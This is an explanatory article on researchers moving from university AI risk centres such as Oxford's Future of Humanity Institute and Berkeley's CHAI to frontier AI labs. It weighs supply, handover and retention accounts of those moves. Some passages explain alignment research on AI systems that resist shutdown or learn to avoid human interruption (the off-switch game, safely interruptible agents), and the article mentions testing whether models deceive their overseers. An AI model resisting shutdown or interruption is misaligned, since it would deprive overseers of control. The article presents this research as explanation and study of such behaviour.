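# Researchers moving from academic AI risk centres to frontier AI labs

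## The university centres and the companies

Between about 2005 and 2024, a few university centres made the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) a subject of academic research. Many of their staff and students later took jobs at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, especially DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their departures raise the question of how much research on the dangers of AI still takes place outside the companies whose products it examines.

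An AI risk centre is a university unit whose stated work includes catastrophic or existential risk from AI. An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models.

### The centres

The oldest centre was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 inside the Faculty of Philosophy, with three years of funding from the technology entrepreneur James Martin. Bostrom began with three researchers, who worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, the use of drugs, genetics or devices to improve human abilities. Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) dates the turn to AI to about 2011. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller.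 FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Sandberg was one of the first three researchers and admits that his history is not unbiased, but the journalist Tom Ough gives much the same outline.

Just before the pandemic FHI had about 40 staff, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors. By then it employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. In 2017 Allan Dafoe set up its Governance of AI Program, which became its largest team and left the university in 2021 as the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). From 2018 FHI also ran a two-year programme for young researchers and funded Oxford doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology. It deliberately kept contracts short, at two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that it offered an extension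 to perhaps 30% of the people it hired. Most people it hired would have needed another employer within a few years, regardless of what the companies did. Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024, after a freeze on hiring and fundraising that began in 2020.

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who later invested early in Anthropic, announced the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), one of two centres at Cambridge, in November 2012, before they had premises or long-term funding. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, until then FHI's administrator, became its first executive director. It stayed tiny until grants arrived in 2015. According to CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016), it grew from one researcher to eight over the following year. Apart from Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh, the team had seven named members,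 and only Yang Liu, who studied decision theory for advanced AI, worked mainly on AI. The others covered biological risk, disaster law, population ethics and similar subjects. CSER still had that breadth in early 2025, when it listed 18 full-time staff, ten of them in research posts. A centre like this could supply AI companies with only a few people even if all its AI specialists left.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) began as a side project of CSER and opened in October 2016 to work solely on AI. According to Price's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, the Leverhulme Trust provided core funding of £10 million over ten years, and the centre had partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. It divided its work into about ten projects, each led by an academic and most with one or more postdoctoral researchers. Some were technical, such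 as reliably aligning AI with human values; others dealt with democracy or the stories people tell about AI. The University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* describes the centre's disciplines as ranging from machine learning to literary studies. Since November 2023, CFI and CSER have been part of a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, along with a centre on human-inspired AI.

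At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) the nearest equivalent is the research group of Max Tegmark, a physics professor who turned to AI. It is a centre only in a loose sense, since it recently consisted of Tegmark, four doctoral students and one master's student. They work mainly on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a trained neural network performs internally. Tegmark has told the Future of Life Institute that he would trust a superintelligence to be beneficial only if he could prove it. He co-founded the institute in 2014 and is its president. It is a non-profit that organises conferences and makes research grants, but it is not part of MIT, so a person who leaves its staff for a company has not left a university. MIT gained a second alignment group in 2021, when Dylan Hadfield-Menell arrived from Berkeley as an assistant professor.

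Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) sits in a computer science laboratory, whereas the other centres grew up mostly among philosophers and social scientists. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded it in 2016. According to *Progress Report* (Russell 2023), its student researchers published 32 papers in the year to April 2023, and gifts from independent donors supported the centre. Its doctoral students learn machine learning in one of the field's best-known departments, so companies would want to hire many of them whether or not they cared about safety.

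### The companies

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis spoke at FHI's first AI conference in January 2011. Google bought the company in 2014 and merged it with another of its AI groups in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. OpenAI started in San Francisco in December 2015 as a non-profit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk among its founders, and added a for-profit arm in 2019. A group of former OpenAI staff led by Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021.

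DeepMind and OpenAI were both hiring technical safety researchers by 2016, about five years after FHI began to do so. Before then, paid jobs in this work were mostly at FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. In governance, the universities had almost no head start. FHI launched its governance programme in 2017, DeepMind opened an ethics and society unit that October, and OpenAI had a policy team by 2018. DeepMind formed its team for the long-term governance of advanced AI around 2021. Anthropic had both technical safety and governance staff from its first year, since its founders included people from OpenAI's safety and policy teams.

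### Two kinds of research

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. One example is the "off-switch game", which Hadfield-Menell and his advisers at Berkeley published in 2017. A robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot does not know *u*, the value of the action to the person. Acting at once is worth the average of *u*, and switching off is worth zero. Waiting is worth the average of the larger of *u* and zero, because the person will allow a good action and stop a bad one.

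Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, while waiting for a person to decide is worth 6 because the person blocks the bad case. So a robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to leave its off switch alone. But a robot that is certain the action is worth 10 gains nothing by waiting, and if the person wrongly switches it off one time in ten, waiting is worth only 9. The argument therefore depends on the robot's doubt and the person's competence, and designers would have to ensure both.

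AI governance research concerns the laws, institutions and company rules that shape how people build and use AI. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at FHI proposed a "windfall clause", a company's promise to give away a rising share of its profits if AI ever made them larger than any firm's before. The idea is that such a promise costs little while the windfall is improbable. The clause would be hard to enforce, because the company would owe the money just when it had become powerful enough to resist paying.

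### What counts as a move

A move means taking paid work at a frontier lab after holding a post, studentship or fellowship at a centre. Advising, visiting and co-authoring do not count as moves. Many people had these looser ties to the centres, and including them could greatly overstate how many researchers in the field were former staff.

An internship at a centre does not count as a post. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, wrote a paper on economic growth and existential risk while interning at FHI, and years later he worked at OpenAI. Counting that as a move from Oxford would give the institute too much credit for his career, since his stay was short. An internship at a company does not count as a move if the student then returns to their degree.

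Visitors raise the same problem in a weaker form. In the year to August 2016 CSER hosted Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike, both of whom went to DeepMind, but visiting Cambridge does not mean they moved there from Cambridge. Summer visitors stayed longer and did more. CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* (2020) credits the previous summer's four visitors with papers, a report and work on a database, but they still count as visitors.

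A doctoral student (called a DPhil student at Oxford) who takes a regular company job counts as having moved on the day the job starts, even if the thesis is unfinished. A person can therefore be both a student and a mover. Lawrence Chan of CHAI joined METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, in January 2023 while still a PhD student at Berkeley, and he would have been both if METR were a frontier lab.

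Professors can also hold a university post and a lab job at once. Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor since 2008 and a member of CHAI's faculty, was a research scientist at OpenAI during 2016 and 2017. A professor who takes leave for a salaried lab job counts as having moved while the leave lasts. The return is also worth recording, because the university loses much less if the professor comes back. A paid adviser who keeps a university job has not moved, though the fee matters when judging the adviser's independence.

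A researcher's first destination, meaning the first job after leaving a centre, can differ from the job that people remember. For someone who went from FHI to GovAI in 2021 and then to a lab, the first destination was a non-profit. Affiliations can also suggest the wrong centre. CSER listed Dafoe as a research affiliate in early 2025, when he worked at Google DeepMind, but he had left FHI, not CSER.

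These rules make a clear difference to Berkeley's figures. CHAI's *Our People* gives later occupations for 22 alumni, the most recent of whom left in 2024. Three were at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and none at Anthropic, so a little under a quarter were at frontier labs. Five had faculty posts, and five worked at AI safety non-profits. A looser definition of a frontier lab would add two more, at Google outside DeepMind and at Meta, bringing the total to seven.

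Counting only first destinations gives a lower figure. Announcements by CHAI (2020) and CHAI (2021) and Russell's report for 2022–23 name eleven departing people, of whom only Rohin Shah and Michael Dennis went straight to a frontier lab, both to DeepMind. These are small numbers from notices that the centre chose to publish. The notices also omit professors. Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's Berkeley faculty, went on to lead AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, but no list of alumni includes her. Even so, the numbers make it hard to believe that every alignment research centre sends most of its people to the labs.

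### What counts as independent

Research is independent, in the basic sense, if its authors do not work for a frontier lab. Three other tests can give different results: whether a lab paid for the work, whether the authors had the model access to do the study without a lab's permission, and whether a lab could delay, alter or stop the paper.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) is a mixed case. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Armstrong of FHI asked how to keep a learning system from learning to resist or seek human interruption, and proved that some standard learning methods already meet this requirement. The paper fails the employer test because Orseau worked at DeepMind. It half fails on money because DeepMind paid him and Oxford paid Armstrong. It passes on access because anyone can check a proof without a company's model. Freedom to publish is harder to judge from outside, because DeepMind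 may have had the power to stop the paper even though it let it appear.

Even funding that doesn't come from a lab often has ties to one. In 2015, FHI researchers received $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute's first grant round. Musk had paid for most of that round, and he helped found OpenAI that December. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that became FHI's largest funder, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Neither donor was a frontier lab, so FHI passes the money test as stated, but its funders had an interest in how at least one lab fared.

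Model access has become the hardest test of independence for academics to pass. A university team that studies a commercial chatbot through its public interface may have no employment or funding ties to the company, but it still depends on the company, which can change or withdraw the model halfway through the study. Russell's group and its collaborators avoided this problem when they found a simple strategy that beat superhuman Go programs. They trained their attacker over a very large number of games against KataGo, whose trained network anyone can download, so they did not need any company's agreement. Dennis, who co-wrote the paper, joined DeepMind afterwards, so the change of employer applies only to his later papers.

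## Three accounts of what the moves meant

Writers on the subject mostly agree that AI companies have gained people whom universities trained or paid, but they give three accounts of what that means. On the supply account, the centres mainly trained staff for companies, and the public lost independent experts. On the handover account, the centres wanted their ideas to spread beyond the university, and the people who joined labs took those ideas with them. On the retention account, the universities lost people they could have kept.

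All three accounts can be true of the same career. A researcher at FHI might have held a contract that Oxford would not renew, joined a lab because she thought she could do more good there, and then found that the company's lawyers had a say in what she published. The accounts conflict only over what was typical and what would have happened otherwise.

### The supply account

Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier (2026) make this argument about universities in general in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*. Researchers at the labs work with models months ahead of those the public can use, and Chandar and Frazier report that AI agents at OpenAI do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. They argue that people who can use AI in this way will be more productive and more powerful than those who can't, and they call the place where this power is collecting the "Silicon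 Tower". Friends and colleagues of theirs have left academic posts at Stanford and the University of Texas, where the two work. They warn in the article's subtitle that "society risks losing the expertise to govern what those labs build".

The companies now also hire from outside computer science. Between May and July 2026, Google and Anthropic hired three leading economics professors who study AI's effect on jobs (Tiku, 2026, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, Washington Post). The firms have also recruited from philosophy and public policy departments, the kind that supplied much of the AI risk centres' staff.

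The argument also needs a premise about what happens to experts after they join a lab, since they keep their knowledge when they change employers. Tiku's article mentions observers who worry that corporate backing distorts how researchers approach their work. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an anonymous former OpenAI employee described the company's review of papers as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. The former employee said that most comments from outside the research team concerned how a paper would look, and that researchers avoided projects they doubted they could publish. This is one person's testimony, but the public would not notice such a loss, because it cannot see the studies that researchers decide not to start.

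Critics were making similar arguments before the latest wave of hiring. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), Meredith Whittaker argued that the celebrated advances of the previous decade owed much less to new science than to data and computing power held by a few companies. Because researchers need these resources, she warned, the companies could influence what they study and deprive policymakers and the public of knowledge about AI's costs. The same year, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) added that the firms governments might want to regulate also produce and control the data regulators would need.

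These critics all write about AI or technology research at large, so applying their charge to FHI, the Cambridge centres or the MIT groups extends it. Transformer's article comes closest, since it traces alignment research through Bostrom at Oxford and CHAI at Berkeley and notes that companies and non-profits now do a growing share of the work. But it attributes the shift to the cost of computing, the pace of the field and the secrecy around the best models, and doesn't blame the centres for training the companies' staff.

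The extension also assumes that some people became useful to labs only because of the centres. Tiku's article reports that Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematics professor at the University of Toronto, announced minutes after winning the Fields Medal in July 2026 that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. His case points the other way, because a lab can hire safety staff without waiting for an AI risk centre to train them. The centres probably mattered more in the years when almost nobody else taught the subject.

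The supply account has a more basic difficulty, which comes from its own supporters' arguments. If universities already depend on companies for data and computing power, as Whittaker argued, a researcher who stays at a university is not very independent either, and the public loses less than it seems when she leaves. Similarly, if the newest knowledge exists only inside the labs, as Chandar and Frazier assume, an expert who refuses to join them will gradually know less about the systems she is supposed to help govern.

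Their best reply is that an outsider can publish unwelcome findings and advise a government without an employer's permission. How much this freedom matters depends on the work. An economist studying layoffs, or a lawyer working out who should pay when an AI system causes harm, can do a great deal without seeing an unreleased model, but someone testing whether the newest models deceive the people overseeing them can do much less.

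It is also unclear how far companies dominate published research. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, compared about 9,250 papers with public code and found that purely academic studies still outnumber the rest and still differ from those with industry authors, though mixed teams lean towards industry's questions and methods. The sample covers fields such as computer vision and language processing but has no alignment category. A defender of the supply account can accept the finding, since her complaint is about knowledge of unreleased systems, which a count of published papers can't measure.

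Researchers who leave universities don't always join companies. Some non-profits, such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research, study AI safety outside the labs. In contrast, METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs. Transformer has raised the concern that this group is small and close-knit. Many of its members share friends, offices and funders. The main shared funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which has put more than $205 million into this kind of AI work since January 2024. It was also FHI's largest funder and is the main funder of Transformer. The public may still have experts who don't work for a lab, but many of them rely on the same funder.

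### The handover account

The handover account comes mainly from FHI's own staff. Sandberg describes the institute's job as finding questions that deserved attention, showing that researchers could make progress on them and then, with luck, passing them to others as the subject matured. He compares FHI to a greenhouse that sheltered a neglected topic and drew bright people to it. Once the topic could survive outside, the last steps were "setting it free, and moving onto the next seedlings".

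FHI was a small group and could not work on every important question, so it looked for those that few others had taken up. Once a topic had plenty of researchers, a researcher at FHI could contribute more by working on something new. This is also why FHI tried to interest policymakers, entrepreneurs and researchers in other fields, instead of writing only for fellow academics. Sandberg's idea of building a field includes founding organisations and helping to steer money towards them.

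The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had given up topics before. It wound down most of its work on human enhancement from about 2010, partly because the academic debate had settled into fixed positions and partly because AI and existential risk seemed more urgent. It later passed its research on systemic risk in the insurance industry to another Oxford institute. AI was a much bigger topic, and FHI's staff considered their work on it a greater success. FHI's closing statement said that leading AI labs, governments, non-profits and specialised university centres were now working on topics that had once barely survived at the edge of a philosophy department. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of his book on people who work to prevent catastrophes, Ough (2025) reports that dozens of former FHI staff work in labs, think tanks and government agencies, and credits them with helping to shape how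 society manages AI.

The weak point of this account is that an institute can pass on a topic without passing on its people. Sandberg stayed at Oxford and kept working on the ethics of enhancement after FHI's attention had moved elsewhere. His greenhouse passage is about fields of study, and he doesn't mention companies in it. FHI set up its programme for young researchers in 2018 because applicants for its own jobs seemed too narrow and too uninterested in connecting their work with other people's. It seems to have been training people for its own kind of research.

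Other parts of Sandberg's history fit badly with the idea of a plan. He writes that the governance team that became GovAI left Oxford in 2021 to escape restrictions imposed by the philosophy faculty's administrators. He does not say that the topic had outgrown FHI. He also calls it unfortunate that the hiring freeze cost FHI its lead researchers and most promising juniors, which he would have had less reason to regret if their leaving had been the purpose. And as a member of FHI writing as it closed, he had an obvious reason to find a purpose in what happened.

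A defender of the handover account can answer that nobody needed to plan each departure. An institute that relied on short contracts and wanted to start new fields must have expected its staff to take the work elsewhere, and in AI the companies were soon among the few places hiring. Sandberg thinks FHI was very successful at producing successor organisations but concedes that many of them have different goals. The handover account is therefore more convincing as a claim about what FHI was willing to let happen than about what it intended.

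Ideas can also do harm when they spread as intended. Altman praised *Superintelligence* when he was running a start-up programme, before OpenAI existed, and Ough raises the possibility that people like Altman would have been less aware of the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, told Ough that a good part of the institute's research was low quality and perhaps even harmful to the understanding of global risk. Bostrom says it is too early to tell whether FHI was a success. Ough guesses that without FHI the world would still have invented AI governance, but later and with fewer experts. On that view, FHI mainly gave people more time to work on AI governance, and the value of that time depends on how people used it, including people inside the labs.

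The account must also explain why someone who cares about AI risk would work for a company that builds the technology that poses it. Career advisers have debated this publicly for years, especially in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and influenced FHI's choice of topics. The argument for joining is that labs will hire someone to work on safety, and it should be someone who takes the danger seriously and can work on the newest models. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit that began in Oxford, has treated safety jobs at labs as a way to do a lot of good, though with warnings.

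*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against these moves. Even if a recruit reaches a position from which she can restrict harmful uses of a model, her advisers must weigh that against the talented engineers they have also sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, some of whom will end up building products. They must also consider that safety research improves the company's image. A firm that looks careful may avoid stricter rules, which the post calls "align-washing". Other advisers go further and tell engineers always to refuse jobs at the labs, because a lab's main output is more capable AI, whatever its safety team does.

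Much of this dispute depends on how easily a lab could replace the people it hires. If the next applicant would have been nearly as good, sending an engineer to Anthropic speeds the company up very little. According to the post, the gap between the best candidates and the next best could be large. The same reasoning applies to safety researchers. If a lab could replace them just as easily, their joining does little good as well as little harm. The handover account therefore holds only if people from the centres were hard to replace. That is most plausible for the early years, when few others knew the subject, and for people whose new employers let them influence decisions.

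### The retention account

Bostrom and Sandberg also hold a version of the retention account, and they blame Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. FHI had enough money to keep its staff. In 2018 Open Philanthropy awarded it £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the faculty's history. Sandberg writes that much of it went unspent because the faculty had too few administrators to process new hires and then stopped FHI from hiring.

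After both the funder and the university had approved one small grant, FHI's administrators still had to read and write 308 emails before they could spend it. Bostrom told Ough that the faculty thought of hiring as finding someone to teach ancient philosophy and, 40 years later, finding a successor, whereas FHI needed to change direction quickly. Sandberg said it was almost impossible to appoint a senior researcher from a discipline other than philosophy. FHI also lost at least one project because of slow administration. Jan Kulveit, who led its forecasting of Covid-19 in the first wave, was offered philanthropic money to extend the forecasts to the whole world. The university found the money too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

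The account also assumes that people wanted to stay. There is fairly good evidence of this for the senior staff, who discussed joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics faculty and leaving the university altogether, and who stayed partly because they valued the connection with Oxford. The evidence is weaker for the junior staff, whose wishes Ough and Sandberg mostly do not record.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the story of an innocent institute and an obstructive faculty. He managed FHI for about four years from 2011 before he ran CSER, so he knew both universities. He later wrote that "FHI constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When he arrived, his colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh arranged to meet the man once a month. He found that FHI could do nearly everything it wanted if it sometimes followed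 a procedure it had been ignoring or told somebody who needed to know. The administrator became an ally, and once worked on Easter Monday to sort out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks FHI was right to keep its intellectual independence, but that by also fighting over matters unrelated to its ideas, it used up the goodwill it needed for disputes that did concern them. Others who worked there make similar criticisms. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, wrote in his August 2021 resignation letter that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well meant but set FHI back by about a year after it reached the faculty. Sandberg admits that FHI did not invest enough in university politics.

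Oxford has said little. It publicly described the closure as the outcome of a regular review of how it organises research, and said it expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work. Bostrom says Oxford's stated reason to him was that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI. Within four months the university announced a new Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, with entirely different staff. The Global Priorities Institute, the faculty's other young institute with similar interests, was still open when FHI closed, and Ough thinks other academics found its work easier to recognise. It lasted longer than FHI under the same faculty, which supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's account. The comparison is imperfect, though, because FHI was larger and depended more on hiring people who were not philosophers.

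Even if FHI's management caused half of the trouble, Oxford still lost researchers whom a better arrangement might have kept, so the question of blame is a lesser problem for the retention account. FHI's own short contracts are a bigger one, because even in its best years the institute let most people go. The faculty's freeze can explain why FHI did not replace them, but it cannot by itself explain why they left.

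Several of FHI's last senior researchers went to non-profits, and Armstrong co-founded a start-up that tries to build safe AI. To explain moves to frontier labs in particular, the retention account also has to show why a researcher whom Oxford let down would choose OpenAI over another university. The obvious reason is pay, which universities cannot match. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, argues that they should not try, because competing on salary could mean taking money from the same billionaires who back the technology companies and would widen existing pay gaps among academics. The essay recommends that universities build a broad system in which researchers can do well at every level. If that advice is sound, universities could keep people whose reasons for leaving go beyond money.

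So far the retention account covers only one Oxford faculty. At Cambridge, CSER and CFI survived inside a larger institute, and Tegmark's group at MIT is still working. Extending the account to these groups would require some other cause, such as a shortage of permanent posts or computing power.

### Four questions

The accounts differ on where researchers went, why they went, what they did in the labs and what research remained outside. People who hold each account should expect roughly the following answers.

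| Question | Supply account | Handover account | Retention account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did people go? | Mostly to frontier labs, often as a first destination | To labs, governments, non-profits and other universities, with the centres' topics | To whoever was hiring, with departures bunching after a freeze or closure |
| Why did they go? | Labs offered pay, computing power and better models | They thought they could reduce risk more from inside | Contracts ran out, and the university could not or would not offer another |
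| What did they do in the labs? | What the company needed, including products and public relations | Work on the centres' own topics, with some influence on decisions | Research they would gladly have done at a university |
| What research remained outside? | Little, and mostly without access to the best models | A growing field that no longer depended on one centre | Gaps where centres closed, and steady work where universities kept their staff |

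The supply account and the handover account both imply that many people joined labs, so destinations alone will not separate them. The proportions who went to each kind of employer are more useful. If most of FHI's people went to non-profits, governments and other universities, the centre did not mainly train staff for companies, even if those who joined OpenAI or DeepMind became prominent. Dates are more useful for testing the retention account, because a freeze that began in 2020 cannot explain why a researcher left FHI for a lab in 2017.

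Motives are harder to establish. People tend to give their most respectable reason, and someone who moved for both salary and influence will probably mention influence. It helps to know what else they could have done, for instance whether they had a university contract to return to or had turned down a faculty post. If a lab would have hired a student anyway, neither the supply account nor the handover account explains much about the move.

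What people did inside the labs should be the best test, since persuading a company to delay an unsafe model is very different from reassuring legislators about it. Job titles won't show the difference. If the forum post about align-washing is right, even excellent alignment research can serve as publicity, so research output is weak evidence too. Better evidence would be a decision that delayed the company or cost it money, and that it would not have made without people from the centres.

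Which account best fits the research that remained outside the labs may depend on the measure. The number of independent researchers could grow many times over while their share of the field shrank, so supporters of the handover and supply accounts could each cite a true figure. Anyone counting academic papers would also need to count how many of the researchers who wrote them could examine a frontier model at all.

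## Where people from the Future of Humanity Institute went

FHI is the natural first case for testing the three accounts. Its researchers had been meeting people from the companies for years before taking jobs there, and some of the moves grew out of those meetings.

### Early contacts

Sandberg recalls that FHI circulated an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* to attendees at the January 2011 conference where Demis Hassabis spoke. Hassabis, who headed a company that hoped to build general AI, could therefore have read Bostrom's case for fearing it three years before the book came out. He was still visiting FHI in the middle of the decade, according to Ough.

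Many AI practitioners doubted that there was any real science in AI safety. FHI's researchers responded by attending and publishing at AI conferences, where they met company researchers working on similar problems. The 2016 paper on interruptible agents, which Stuart Armstrong wrote with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, dates from this period.

Orseau and Armstrong studied how interruptions can change what a robot learns to prefer. Suppose a warehouse robot can earn 6 points by sorting boxes indoors, or 10 by going outside to fetch more. It rains on half of all days, and then a person stops the robot outside and sends it back empty-handed, so a trip earns 5 points on average. A robot that learns from what actually happens after it goes out will come to prefer sorting, because the interruptions have taught it to avoid the place where they happen. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning, a common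 learning method, avoids this problem under certain conditions, because it scores a trip by the best thing the robot could have done once outside, which is still worth 10. Sarsa, a closely related method, scores the trip by what the robot really did next, so it needs a small change to avoid the problem too.

Miles Brundage, a research fellow at FHI, worked with OpenAI staff on a policy report before joining the company in 2018. The report came out in February of that year and followed a 2017 FHI workshop on how criminals and governments might misuse AI. Brundage was its lead author, and his co-authors included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who both worked at OpenAI and later helped to found Anthropic.

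### Alignment researchers

Jan Leike's career is the fullest example of a move in alignment research, and it has taken him to all three frontier labs. He came to FHI in 2016 after a doctorate in Australia on the theory of learning agents. A photograph in Sandberg's history shows him working there that year with Armstrong and Tom Everitt. (Everitt also went to DeepMind later, but he was a doctoral student at the Australian National University, so his time in Oxford was a visit.)

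By June 2017 Leike was at DeepMind and had published, with colleagues there and at OpenAI, a way to train an AI system from human judgements. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the system trains on those predictions. Fewer than a thousand comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task that is hard to write a scoring rule for. Ough notes that the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, now underlies every major large language model.

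Leike moved to OpenAI in January 2021 and led its alignment work. He resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month.

He left Oxford about three years before the hiring freeze, so the freeze did not cause his departure. FHI's part in his career is harder to judge, because he arrived with a relevant doctorate, stayed for about a year at most, and DeepMind might well have hired him anyway. Supporters of the supply account can count him among the people who moved from a centre to a company, but they can't credit FHI with much of his training. He kept in touch after leaving, joining a safety discussion at FHI in January 2018 and publishing a paper in 2021 with several Oxford researchers, including Dafoe, on AI conferences that ask authors to describe the wider effects of their work.

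Even people who had worked on the same small project could go on to different careers. In 2017 William Saunders, Girish Sastry, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Owain Evans tested a way to stop a program from doing something disastrous while it learns. A person watched a program play Atari games for about four hours and blocked any move that would cause a "catastrophe", which the researchers had defined in advance. The researchers then trained a second program to copy the person's decisions and take over. It prevented every catastrophe when they were simple to recognise, but only some when they were more complicated. The researchers concluded that the scheme would take far too much human time in harder settings.

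Half the team, Saunders and Sastry, later worked at OpenAI. Saunders first spent time at Ought, a non-profit that Stuhlmüller had founded. Sandberg describes the team's project as the work of FHI researchers but does not give their posts. If Saunders and Sastry were interns, neither career counts as a move. Evans stayed at FHI for several more years. He and two of its research scholars helped create a test of whether language models give truthful answers, which Ough says major developers still use. Evans now runs Truthful AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley.

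In 2017 Sebastian Farquhar was first author on a report on diplomacy and existential risk for the Global Priorities Project, which FHI ran jointly with the Centre for Effective Altruism. He then did a doctorate in machine learning at Oxford and went on to DeepMind. Oxford as a whole trained him for that job, so it is hard to say how much credit FHI deserves.

### Allan Dafoe and the governance programme

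Allan Dafoe was a professor at Yale, where he worked on peace between great powers, according to the Oxford Martin School's page *Allan Dafoe*. A research group on the global politics of AI began at Yale in 2016, and he started its Oxford counterpart at FHI in 2017. GovAI counts both groups as its predecessors and dates its founding, inside FHI, to 2018.

In 2021 DeepMind offered Dafoe a senior job, but Oxford told him he could not hold both posts. GovAI's standing as an Oxford centre depended on his staying, so its leaders decided to make it a non-profit. They gave this explanation at the time in *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*. Sandberg, writing three years later, mentions only the philosophy faculty's restrictions, not the job offer.

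The two versions are partly compatible. The announcement also says that GovAI had already considered becoming a non-profit, in part because the administrative burden would be much lower, and that most of its members worked outside Oxford. But it says the offer prompted the change. If so, Oxford lost FHI's largest team because a lab had hired one professor and the university would not let him work for both.

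GovAI relaunched with a core team of ten, including Dafoe, who became its president while working at DeepMind. In November 2026 four of the ten were still on its staff: Ben Garfinkel, Markus Anderljung, Noemi Dreksler and Robert Trager. Joslyn Barnhart, its applied research lead at the relaunch, had joined Dafoe at Google DeepMind, and Anne le Roux, its operations manager, had gone to Anthropic. The other three were no longer listed as staff. At least three of the ten have therefore worked at a frontier lab, though Dafoe accepted his job before the new organisation existed.

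Le Roux had worked at FHI before the split, so she went from Oxford to a non-profit and then to a lab. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) says that she became chief of staff to Anthropic's president in early 2023. The same report announces that Emma Bluemke, who had run GovAI's fellowships, was leaving to build new programmes at Anthropic. Both jobs were in management rather than research, so counting alignment papers to measure what companies gained would miss people like them. A growing company may need a good organiser as much as another author.

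Dafoe's double role drew criticism as soon as GovAI announced it. One reader of the announcement asked how a body with a DeepMind employee as co-leader could study the regulation of AI companies, since it might affect the share price of DeepMind's owner, Alphabet. The reply was that GovAI had not yet decided how to manage such conflicts, but that people with a clear conflict would probably withdraw from the decision concerned, and that GovAI was aiming for a board on which no one sector, such as industry, had a majority. GovAI's later conflict-of-interest policy acknowledged that dual roles like Dafoe's needed careful attention. At that point he chaired GovAI's advisory board and led long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind. He left the advisory board in 2024, when it became a formal board of directors, as GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records. Until then GovAI's researchers met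 the basic test of independence, because no lab employed them, but a DeepMind employee advised their organisation.

Several others from the governance programme joined labs and later left. Jade Leung, who helped to found and lead GovAI while it was part of FHI, joined OpenAI. GovAI's *Team* page lists her as chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute and AI adviser to the prime minister. Cullen O'Keefe, who worked on the windfall clause, also joined OpenAI and is now director of research at the Institute for Law & AI. Toby Shevlane went from FHI to GovAI and then to DeepMind, and later co-founded Mantic, an AI forecasting company. Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024.

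Of these five people, including Dafoe, four have left the frontier labs, which complicates the supply account. Leung took what she had learned at OpenAI into government, where she helps run the body that tests the companies' models. So a lab can train people who later work in government, though what a former employee knows about unreleased models must go out of date quickly.

People also kept publishing with former colleagues after they changed employers. In 2024, while both worked at OpenAI, Sastry and Brundage published a long report with researchers from GovAI and elsewhere on governing AI through access to computing power. GovAI lists the report among its own research, but it isn't independent of the AI labs because OpenAI employed Sastry and Brundage.

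### GovAI's fellows

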